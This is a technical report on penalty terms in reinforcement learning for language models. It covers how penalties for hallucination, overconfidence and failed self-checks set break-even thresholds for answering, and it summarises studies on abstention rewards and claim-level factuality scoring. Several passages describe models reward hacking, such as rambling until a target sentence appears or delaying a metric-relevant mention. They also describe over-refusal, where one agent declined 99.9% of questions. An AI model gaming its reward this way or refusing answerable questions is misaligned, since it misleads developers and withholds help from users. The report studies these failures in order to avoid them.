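# Penalty terms for hallucination, overconfidence and failed self-checks in language model training

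## What is a penalty term, and why add one to a language model's reward?

A penalty term is an amount that developers subtract from a language model's reward when they detect a specified fault in one of its answers. The reward is an answer's score during reinforcement learning, which comes after the model has learned to predict text. This report covers three faults: hallucination (a plausible statement that is false or that the supplied source does not support), overconfidence (claiming more certainty than the model's accuracy warrants) and a failed self-check (usually the model misjudging its own answer). A reward that gives points only for correct final answers subtracts nothing for any of these faults.

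### How a reward changes a model

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a prompt. The answers differ because the model draws each word at random from a probability distribution. A program or a second model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The objective usually also penalizes the model for differing from the starting model, which keeps its language fluent.

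The training loop can only reinforce what the model already produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one exact sentence. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. By the same logic, if a model never writes "I don't know", training can't reinforce that answer, however large the penalty for errors.

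The scores come from two main sources. For qualities such as helpfulness, which no program can compute, developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts the score a human rater would give. For mathematics and code, a program can compare the final answer with a key or run tests, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Either way, the whole answer often gets just one score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this sparsity makes it difficult to assign credit, since a single score doesn't show which sentence earned it.

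Many of the experiments on penalties use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. The amount by which an answer exceeds that average is its advantage. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used groups of eight; four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model answers correctly once, wrongly twice, and once writes "I don't know":

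| Answer | Reward (1 if correct, else 0) | Advantage | Reward with 0.5 off for a wrong answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes only the wrong answers less likely, whereas training without it discourages "I don't know" just as strongly as it discourages wrong answers.

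The difference is larger on a question the model cannot answer at all. Take three wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under the plain reward all four earn 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. With the penalty the average is −0.375, so "I don't know" gets +0.375 and each wrong answer −0.125. (Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how strongly a given penalty acts.)

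### The composite reward

With all three faults included, the reward takes this general form:

R = R_task − λ₁H − λ₂O − λ₃V

R_task is the ordinary reward for doing the task. H, O and V measure hallucination, overconfidence and the failed self-check. In the simplest case, each is 1 if the problem is present and 0 if it is absent. Each λ is a penalty weight, which sets how large that penalty is relative to the rest of the reward.

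Suppose the question is who led the company that built the Suez Canal, and the model answers: "Ferdinand de Lesseps. The canal opened in 1871, and there is no doubt about that date. I have checked this." The name matches the answer key, so R_task is 1. But the canal opened in 1869, so H is 1. The model expressed certainty about the false date, so O is 1, and presented it as checked, so V is 1. With illustrative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward is 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.

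In this example, one mistake set off all three deductions, so stating a false date confidently reduces the reward by the sum of the weights. The model could have earned the full 1 by writing only the name, so a penalty on false statements also favours saying less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of this, in which training made the models' claims more accurate and also lowered the average number of claims per answer.

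Developers already subtract a weighted penalty from the task reward to shorten answers. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested a baseline that deducts 0.0001 for every token (a word or piece of a word) of reasoning beyond the first 200, so a correct answer with 1,200 tokens of reasoning earns 0.9 instead of 1. This small deduction lowered the models' accuracy on answerable questions by about nine percentage points.

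### Three separate faults

The Suez answer had everything wrong with it at once, but each fault can occur alone:

- "It may have opened in 1871, but I am not sure" is false but hedged. The model hallucinated without overclaiming.
- "It opened in 1869, I am completely certain" is true. If the model gets such dates right only 70% of the time, it is still an overclaim.
- "It opened in 1869. On checking, that date is wrong" contains a correct answer and a mistaken verdict on it.

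A fact-checker would find nothing to object to in the date of either of the last two.

Unlike hallucinations and failed self-checks, overconfidence shows up only over many answers. It is a failure of calibration, which is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the questions where it states 70% confidence. A penalty applied to one answer at a time can therefore target calibration only indirectly.

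### Detectors and their errors

Applying a penalty requires a detector, which is any program or model that decides whether an answer has a fault. It could be a fact-checking pipeline, a second language model acting as judge, or a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Its true-positive rate is the share of faulty answers it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound answers it flags.

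The detector's true-positive and false-positive rates both matter, and the false-positive rate matters more when hallucinations are rare. If 100 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 90 of them and also 90 of the 900 sound answers, so half of all deductions are mistaken. With a deduction of λ for each flagged answer, faulty answers lose 0.9λ on average and sound ones lose 0.1λ, so the effective penalty is the difference, 0.8λ. If training reduces the number of faulty answers to 20 in 1,000, the same detector makes 18 correct deductions and 98 mistaken ones.

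*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to detect abstention, defined as any response that declines to answer directly, such as by saying "I don't know" or pointing out what the question leaves unspecified. The judge scored 88% accuracy against human labels. That seems good enough for comparing models, but if the judge were a source of reward, it would matter a great deal whether its errors were missed abstentions or false detections, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

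Training also reinforces outputs that score well only because of errors in the detector or the formula. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to produce. In a simple form of it, a model rewarded for including a certain sentence can ramble until the sentence appears. Clay and colleagues added a length penalty to guard against this.

Rewarding abstention can have a more drastic effect. In one experiment in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a model that searches for information before answering received a reward of 0.05 for refusing to answer, and it ended up refusing 99.9% of questions. In any group where every attempt to answer fails, only refusals score above the group's average, so training favours them. The reward described in *Abstain-R1* (2026) guards against this outcome by penalising refusals of solvable problems and, on unsolvable ones,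 reserving 0.7 of the reward for correctly naming the missing information.

### The "hallucination tax"

The main reason to add a penalty despite these hazards is evidence that rewarding only correct answers makes some models worse at declining questions they cannot answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each answer with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. A correct answer earned 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earned 0, so guessing could raise the reward but never lower it. The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

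Song and colleagues then measured how often the models refused questions that have no answer. On 600 mathematics word problems with missing or contradictory information, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. The other three models ended at 0 or 1%. On 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as "Where are all aliens located?", three of the four models ended below 10%, although the training had contained only mathematics.

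Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already answered 70% of the impossible word problems before training, so the reward worsened an existing fault. The detector counted a response as a refusal only if it gave the exact phrase "I don't know" in the box reserved for the final answer. A model that explained in other words why a problem had no solution would have counted as hallucinating, so the measured refusal rates may understate how often models recognised that a problem was impossible.

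In the same study, Song and colleagues addressed this without a penalty by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only a refusal earned a reward of 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the word problems rose to 85%, compared with 8% after standard training, while its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 85% instead of 90%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly changed until 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Tsvilodub and colleagues later found much the same with GRPO in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. When about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, a reward for accuracy alone improved abstention in all four models and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about two points. Changing the training questions can therefore partly replace a penalty.

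The closest thing to an independent replication of this harm comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the RLVR stage at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from and found abstention 24% worse on average. This comparison is weaker evidence about rewards, because at least one of the two reasoning models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, learned by imitating another model's written reasoning.

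Imitation may account for much of the damage. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how many factual questions different models left unattempted. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492, a version trained only to imitate reasoning examples left 76, and a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Almost the whole drop therefore occurred without any reward. Fewer abstentions also didn't always mean worse calibration. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unattempted, compared with 480 for its predecessor DeepSeek-V3, but on the questions both attempted, R1 had higher accuracy (34.6% versus 27.5%) and lower calibration error (0.317 versus 0.496).

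*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of the reward from that of the reasoning more directly. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools. When a request needed a tool the model did not have, the model invented one 34.8% of the time before training and 90.2% after. With the same reward but no written reasoning before each action, the rate after training was only 41.4%.

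The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) treats the idea that rewards favour answering as a hypothesis that still needs randomised comparisons of different rewards on the same questions. That seems about right. Training with a correctness-only reward very likely makes small open models refuse less often when their training data contains no unanswerable questions. It is unclear how much of this decline comes from the reward and how much from learning to reason at length towards a definite answer. These tests also provide little evidence about the largest proprietary models.

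### What every penalty has to specify

Anyone who adds a penalty has to choose what to detect, how to turn a detection into a number, and how much weight to give that number. For example, a second reward from Tsvilodub and colleagues is meant to make models stop reasoning once they notice that a question lacks necessary information. A judge model finds the first sentence of the reasoning that mentions the missing information. The number is the share of the reasoning that comes after that sentence, so a model that first mentions the gap in sentence 5 of 20 gets 0.75. Multiplying this by the weight, 0.5, gives a deduction of 0.375.

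A model can game each choice in a different way. It can reduce the share by stopping sooner, as intended, or by delaying any mention of the gap until the end. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this delay and found that the reasoning got shorter while the first mention stayed where it was or moved earlier.

A badly chosen weight can distort a model's judgments even when the detector makes no mistakes. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small code models to judge whether programs were correct. A verdict of "correct" earned a fixed reward without being checked, while "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. When the expected reward for exposing a bug was twice the fixed reward, both models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times the fixed reward, they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs.

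## How much should a wrong answer cost when the model may decline to answer?

The size of the penalty determines how likely an answer has to be right before attempting it is worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. A model with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − λ(1 − p)

for attempting an answer. This is more than the 0 it gets for abstaining when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is the break-even probability. With no penalty the break-even probability is 0, so even the wildest guess is worth making. A penalty of 0.5 raises it to one third.

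A developer can also start from a target threshold t and solve for the penalty, which gives λ = t/(1 − t):

| Target threshold t | Penalty λ | Average reward for answering at p = 0.6 | Average reward for answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty rises steeply near certainty. A threshold of 99% requires a penalty of 99, so one mistake cancels 99 correct answers.

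Some reward schemes also give points for abstaining. If a correct answer earns c, abstaining earns a and a wrong answer earns w, the break-even probability is (a − w)/(c − w). KnowRL, a method for making reasoning models more factual, uses c = 2, a = 1 and w = −1, so its break-even probability is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 2/3. Rewards of +1, 0 and −2 give the same threshold, so KnowRL is stricter than its 1-point penalty for a wrong answer suggests.

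Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the break-even probability unchanged. Rewards of 1, 0 and −3 therefore set the same 75% threshold as 1, 0.75 and 0. Standard GRPO would train identically on both, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale. The absolute numbers matter when the reward has other terms or the algorithm skips the division.

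### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set the penalty for a wrong answer at 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is a main reason why hallucinations persist. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice on such a test. Whatever a model believes about a question, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores 0.

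In a review of ten influential benchmarks, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. But under its scoring guide, "I don't know" could earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

The argument is that developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores, so the incentive to guess can affect a model even if no benchmark serves as its reward. The connection is more direct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the right-or-wrong grade is the reward. However, Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text but has no pattern from which to infer an arbitrary fact such as a birthday. In their simplified setting, the model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

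A small penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but deducting 0.09 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" questions, in which the prompt states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. They tested four frontier models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The table gives their results for a penalty of 1. The percentages are for prompts without a scoring rule, and the wrong and declined shares are derived from the published scores.

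| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the penalty improved all four models' scores, and with one exception the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. But they still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by always answering "I don't know." Their successors may do better.

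The experiment also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This cut Grok 4's wrong answers from 47% to 15% and its correct ones from 49% to 36%. The method lowered accuracy for all four models tested, but it raised their scores when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty.

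Kalai and colleagues report that under open rubrics the method helps at every penalty, including 0. Including 0 slightly overstates the result, because at that penalty they replaced the abstention step with choosing the better of the two answers.

### Training with a fixed penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where each inhabitant either always lies or always tells the truth. The prompt instructed the model to write "I don't know" if it lacked sufficient confidence. Each value of λ produced a separate model:

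| λ in training | Break-even probability | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 15% wrong, almost no abstention |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 50%, 67% and 83% | Under 2% wrong; abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | 91% | Under 1% wrong; abstained on about 40% of puzzles |
| 20 | 95% | Abstained on everything |

At λ = 1, the share of puzzles solved fell from about 84% to 77.5%, which seems acceptable given that most of the errors disappeared.

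The result at λ = 20 shows why the break-even formula should not be read as a prediction. When the λ = 10 model answered, it was right more than 99% of the time, above the 95% needed to break even at a penalty of 20. Scored with that penalty, it averaged 0.559 per puzzle, while the model trained with a penalty of 20 scored zero. So the best penalty for training can be lower than the penalty that applies when the model is used.

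The likely reason is that early in training, a model that solves 30% of its puzzles loses an average of 13.7 points per attempt at λ = 20, so abstaining scores better before the model has had time to improve. The λ = 10 model went through a similar phase, abstaining on about 90% of puzzles around step 80, but it had recovered by step 300.

The results of this experiment are hard to generalise for two reasons. First, the penalty for exceeding the length limit was 1.5λ, and about 40% of responses exceeded it at the start of training, so raising λ also trained the model to finish sooner. Second, the difficulty of a logic puzzle is visible in its text, whereas an obscure factual question may look just like an easy one.

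An "I don't know" on a puzzle also often reflected a single failed line of reasoning. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave the λ = 1 model the same puzzle up to 64 times, stopping once it gave an answer other than "I don't know", the share solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and errors stayed below 8%.

For factual questions the main evidence is TruthRL, a method from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*. It uses GRPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, so the threshold is 50%. They compared it with a right-or-wrong reward under which abstaining also earned −1. The models trained on one question set, CRAG, and then answered questions from four, with retrieved documents to consult. These are the averages:

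| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, right or wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, +1/0/−1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right or wrong | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, +1/0/−1 | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Llama's rate of correct answers fell by 7.8 points, while its rate of wrong answers fell by 28.9 points. This is a net gain if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the credit for a correct one. The pattern was the same without retrieval. Training also improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reducing its wrong answers on CRAG from 27.1% to 18.2%.

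The learned caution carried over imperfectly to other questions. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, Llama answered 15.0% of questions correctly and 15.9% incorrectly, so its attempts fell just short of break-even.

TruthRL also shows that an unreliable grader can raise the threshold. Wei and colleagues normally used a 70-billion-parameter model to judge correctness. When they replaced it with exact string matching, the trained model abstained on nearly every question, and its published scores imply that it gave no correct answers. The formula explains this result. If the grader accepts only a share s of correct answers, an attempt earns +1 with probability s × p, and the break-even probability rises from t to t/s. With t at 50%, a grader that misses more than half of the correct answers makes abstaining the better choice even when the model is certain to be right.

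### How much should abstaining earn?

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept +1 for correct and −1 for wrong and varied the reward a for abstaining, which puts the break-even probability at (1 + a)/2. They trained two small models with GRPO on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentages correct, wrong and declined:

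| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With four possible answers, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. A model that receives a reward of −0.5 for abstaining therefore never does better by abstaining than by guessing, and neither model abstained.

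Jha and colleagues recommend a reward for declining to answer of between about −0.25 and 0.3. That range suits Qwen, but Granite had already stopped answering most questions at a reward of 0. Granite got just under half of the questions right before training, which is close to the 50% threshold, so a small change in the reward changes whether it is better to answer or decline on many questions at once. The useful range depends on how often the model is right, so developers would have to find it again for each model and subject. The test set had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large shifts are clearly real.

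The same approach failed on open-ended mathematics. The prompt told Granite to write "I don't know" unless it was certain, but Granite almost never wrote this before training. Training with a reward of −0.25 therefore had almost no such answers to reinforce, and afterwards Granite never wrote it at all.

Jha and colleagues then had the model first imitate examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, it declined 39% of the questions, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. They compare this favourably with the untrained model, which got 46% right. But the model that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong, so the abstaining model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is nearly four times the reward for a correct one, or more.

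Agents that search for information before answering do abstain at first, but training removes this behavior. *EchoSpec* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search and rewarded answers that exactly matched the answer key. On questions whose supporting evidence had been deleted from the search collection, the abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps.

Rewarding abstention can restore it, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. *To Answer or to Abstain* gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for refusing, so that reward equals the break-even probability of a correct answer. A reward of 0.05 should make refusing worthwhile only when the chance of success is below 5%. Yet training with this reward produced the near-total refusal described in the previous section, even though the same model trained without it learned to answer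 about half of the questions correctly.

Models that had first imitated 5,000 search sessions by a stronger model didn't collapse. They refused 24% of questions with a refusal reward of 0.2 and 44% with a reward of 0.8. Their accuracy over all questions fell from 55% with no refusal reward to 43% at 0.8, while the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 56% to 75%.

*To Answer or to Abstain* sets a separate refusal reward for each question. It estimates p, the chance of a correct answer, by running an earlier version of the model that never abstains. Refusing then earns 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, refusing earns about 0.45 on a question with a 5% chance of success and 0.02 on one with a 90% chance. A further adjustment lowers the refusal reward when the model refuses more often than these estimates imply, and raises it when the model refuses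 less often.

The adaptive reward with γ = 0.2 did better than the fixed reward of 0.2 on both measures. The search agent got 52.9% of all questions right with the adaptive reward and 48.8% with the fixed one. Of the questions it attempted, it got 66.2% and 64.9% right, respectively. The implied thresholds for answering are similar, at about 25% for the adaptive reward and 20% for the fixed one, but the adaptive reward favors refusal more strongly on questions the agent is unlikely to get right. With a 5% chance of success, refusing earns 0.40 more on average than answering under the adaptive reward, and 0.15 more under the fixed one. This larger gap could explain the improvement, but so could the running adjustment, since the comparison changes both at once.

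*TIAR* (2026) objects that rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer fix the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, however hard the question is. It proposes an abstention reward that falls from +1 when every attempt at the question fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the threshold should depend on how harmful a mistake is, and a hard question doesn't make a mistake more harmful.

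The evidence for question-specific rewards is also mixed. Wei and colleagues tried giving +1 for abstaining on any question the model had failed in all 256 attempts. The net score (correct minus wrong) was 23.2, slightly below the plain version's 25.6.

### Can a stated penalty replace training?

If models adjusted their caution to a penalty stated in the prompt, developers wouldn't need to train on any particular value. Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether 11 frontier models from 2025 did this, using penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer and giving 0 points for "I don't know". On school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% certain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026)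 found similar results with a different selection of models and questions, including some extremely hard questions. The models answered almost everything, even at penalties that called for widespread abstention.

This seems to conflict with Kalai and colleagues' finding that frontier models abstain more as the threshold rises. Prompt wording may explain some of the difference. Kalai and colleagues' prompts stated the probability below which to abstain, while Mohamadi and colleagues' prompts gave only the points, so the model had to work out the threshold. The questions also differed. SimpleQA tests obscure facts, and a model may detect a gap in its knowledge more easily than an error in its own reasoning.

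A model can abstain more often without applying the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point when that line was included, and lowered it by 5.5 points when it wasn't.

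Moon then gave the models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, so they no longer had to estimate their own chances. The prompt asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Poor self-knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain the failure at this size, since the models don't compare the probability with the threshold even when given both numbers.

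Prompts can still help considerably, even without training. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks the model for its confidence, tells it that a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining +0.4, and adds five principles about truthfulness and evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions about little-known facts, down from 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

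Under the announced payoffs, though, the model still answered too often. Answering beat abstaining only when an answer had more than a 70% chance of being right, and only about 64% of the model's answers were right. It would have scored about 0.34 per question, compared with 0.4 for abstaining every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also fell short of 0.4, at about 0.37.

GPT-5 mini's responses to more extreme payoffs show that it wasn't calculating expected payoffs. Zong and colleagues found that it avoided 48% of its would-be errors by abstaining when the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, and 47% when the penalty was 100. Raising the abstention payoff from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%. But at that payoff, abstaining scores higher than even a certain correct answer, and the model still answered about two thirds of the questions it would have gotten right. The announced payoffs seem to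 work mostly as a hint that abstaining is welcome.

Another option is to train the model with many penalties and state the current one in each prompt, so that it learns to adjust to the stated penalty. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried this with Qwen3-14B and found no consistent gains. Each run used only 504 training questions, so the result doesn't rule out success at a larger scale. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold, but it didn't consistently follow thresholds that were absent from training. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance.

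A more promising approach uses ordinary code to compare the confidence estimate with the threshold. Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model to estimate how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, and released the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this selector released 30.9% of answers, with an error rate of 14.5%. A simpler filter based on the original model's estimates released 20.2%, with an error rate of 23.0%.

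Raising the threshold of such a filter cannot increase the number of answers released. But the filter relies on accurate estimates, and these transfer poorly to other questions. Terven and colleagues' selector did worse than always abstaining on a second question set. Moon's filter, whose estimates were calibrated on TriviaQA, also lost its advantage on questions about rarer facts.

For now, a penalty in training mostly produces a model with one fixed level of caution. Someone who needs several levels can train several models, as Mohamadi and colleagues did, or filter one model's answers and recalibrate the filter for each kind of question.

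### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about the value they chose. Kalai and colleagues point to two documents. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with every confidence threshold between 0 and 100%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, which implies a threshold of 50%. That score is for evaluating a finished model, and the training reward may be quite different.

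There is also good reason not to settle on a single penalty, because some wrong answers do more harm than others. As Kalai and colleagues note, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator, and overstating that limit is worse than making a small error when helping a student revise. Users rarely state how sure they need the model to be. A model trained with a single penalty treats all these mistakes as equally harmful, unless it has also learned to judge the stakes from the question.

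## How are unsupported claims in a long answer counted and priced?

A grader can mark a short factual answer as right, wrong or missing, but a biography may contain thirty statements, some true and some false, and usually has no answer key. To penalise hallucinations in a long answer, developers therefore split it into claims, check each claim against evidence and combine the results into a number.

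### From a biography to a score

Suppose a model writes this biography:

"Ferdinand de Lesseps was born in Versailles in 1805. He led the company that built the Suez Canal, which opened in 1871. He later led a French attempt to dig a canal through Panama, which failed. He was unusually charming and learned to ride at the age of four."

A language model first extracts the claims, rewriting the text as short statements that make sense on their own. "He" becomes "Ferdinand de Lesseps", and "a man of rare charm" drops out because no evidence could settle it. A search program then looks for passages about each claim, in Wikipedia or on the web. Finally a verifier, usually another language model, compares each claim with its passages and labels it:

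| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| De Lesseps was born in Versailles | Supported |
| De Lesseps was born in 1805 | Supported |
| De Lesseps led the company that built the Suez Canal | Supported |
| The Suez Canal opened in 1871 | Refuted |
| De Lesseps led a French attempt to dig a canal through Panama | Supported |
| The Panama attempt failed | Supported |
| De Lesseps learned to ride at the age of four | Not enough information |

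Factual precision is the share of claims with support, here 5 out of 7, or 0.71. The remaining 0.29 is the hallucination rate, which can serve as H in the composite reward. Subtracting this rate has the same effect in training as a "factuality reward" that adds precision with the same weight, because the two rewards differ by a constant that cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

The method comes from three tools for evaluating finished models, which Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* FActScore splits biographies into "atomic facts", each stating a single piece of information. SAFE extends the approach to other subjects, resolves vague references, filters out irrelevant claims and, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), runs web searches for each fact. VeriScore's developers objected that SAFE's filter also removed many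 checkable claims. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and considers neighbouring sentences, but it gives credit for any supported claim, even one irrelevant to the question.

Developers also have to decide how to score a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, such as the one about the riding lessons. Counting it as a failure gives the score of 0.71, while deducting only for contradictions gives 6/7, or 0.86. The first rule penalises true statements when the search misses the evidence for them, while the second lets a model invent obscure details without penalty.

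*FARCA* (2026) uses a sliding scale. Its verifier gives each claim a support score h between 0 and 1, and the claim contributes 2h − 1, so full support counts as +1, no support as −1 and a score of 0.5 as 0. The verifier then scores the claim again without the passages that mattered most. If the score barely changes, the verdict depended little on the evidence, so the claim gets less weight.

### Why precision alone favours short answers

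An answer with ten claims, eight of them true, has a precision of 0.8, while an answer with a single true claim has a precision of 1.0. A model rewarded for precision can therefore increase its reward by including only the claims it is most sure of.

The incentive to leave out uncertain claims also gets stronger as the answer's precision rises. If S of an answer's T claims are true, adding another with probability p of being true changes the expected precision from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1). This is an increase only if p is greater than S/T, the answer's current precision. For example, if 95% of the claims are true, adding one that is 90% likely to be true lowers the expected precision.

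Giving each supported claim a fixed reward of 1 and each unsupported claim a fixed penalty of λ would avoid this drift. The threshold would stay at λ/(1 + λ), as it does for short answers. But the model would raise its expected score by adding every claim above the threshold, including many that nobody asked for.

Another common remedy is to combine precision with recall at K, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. The combined score, F1@K, is their harmonic mean. With K = 20, an answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.53, and an answer with one safe, supported claim scores 0.10. Here too, any supported claim counts towards the target.

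### Adding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combine three parts in one reward:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. The first part is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero. The second part rewards detail, but each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

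Adding 1 to the claim count also changes the incentive. An answer with eight true claims out of ten now scores 0.73, while an answer with one safe claim scores 0.5. Without the added 1, the single safe claim would score higher. The effect fades as answers get longer, because adding 1 to 40 claims makes little difference.

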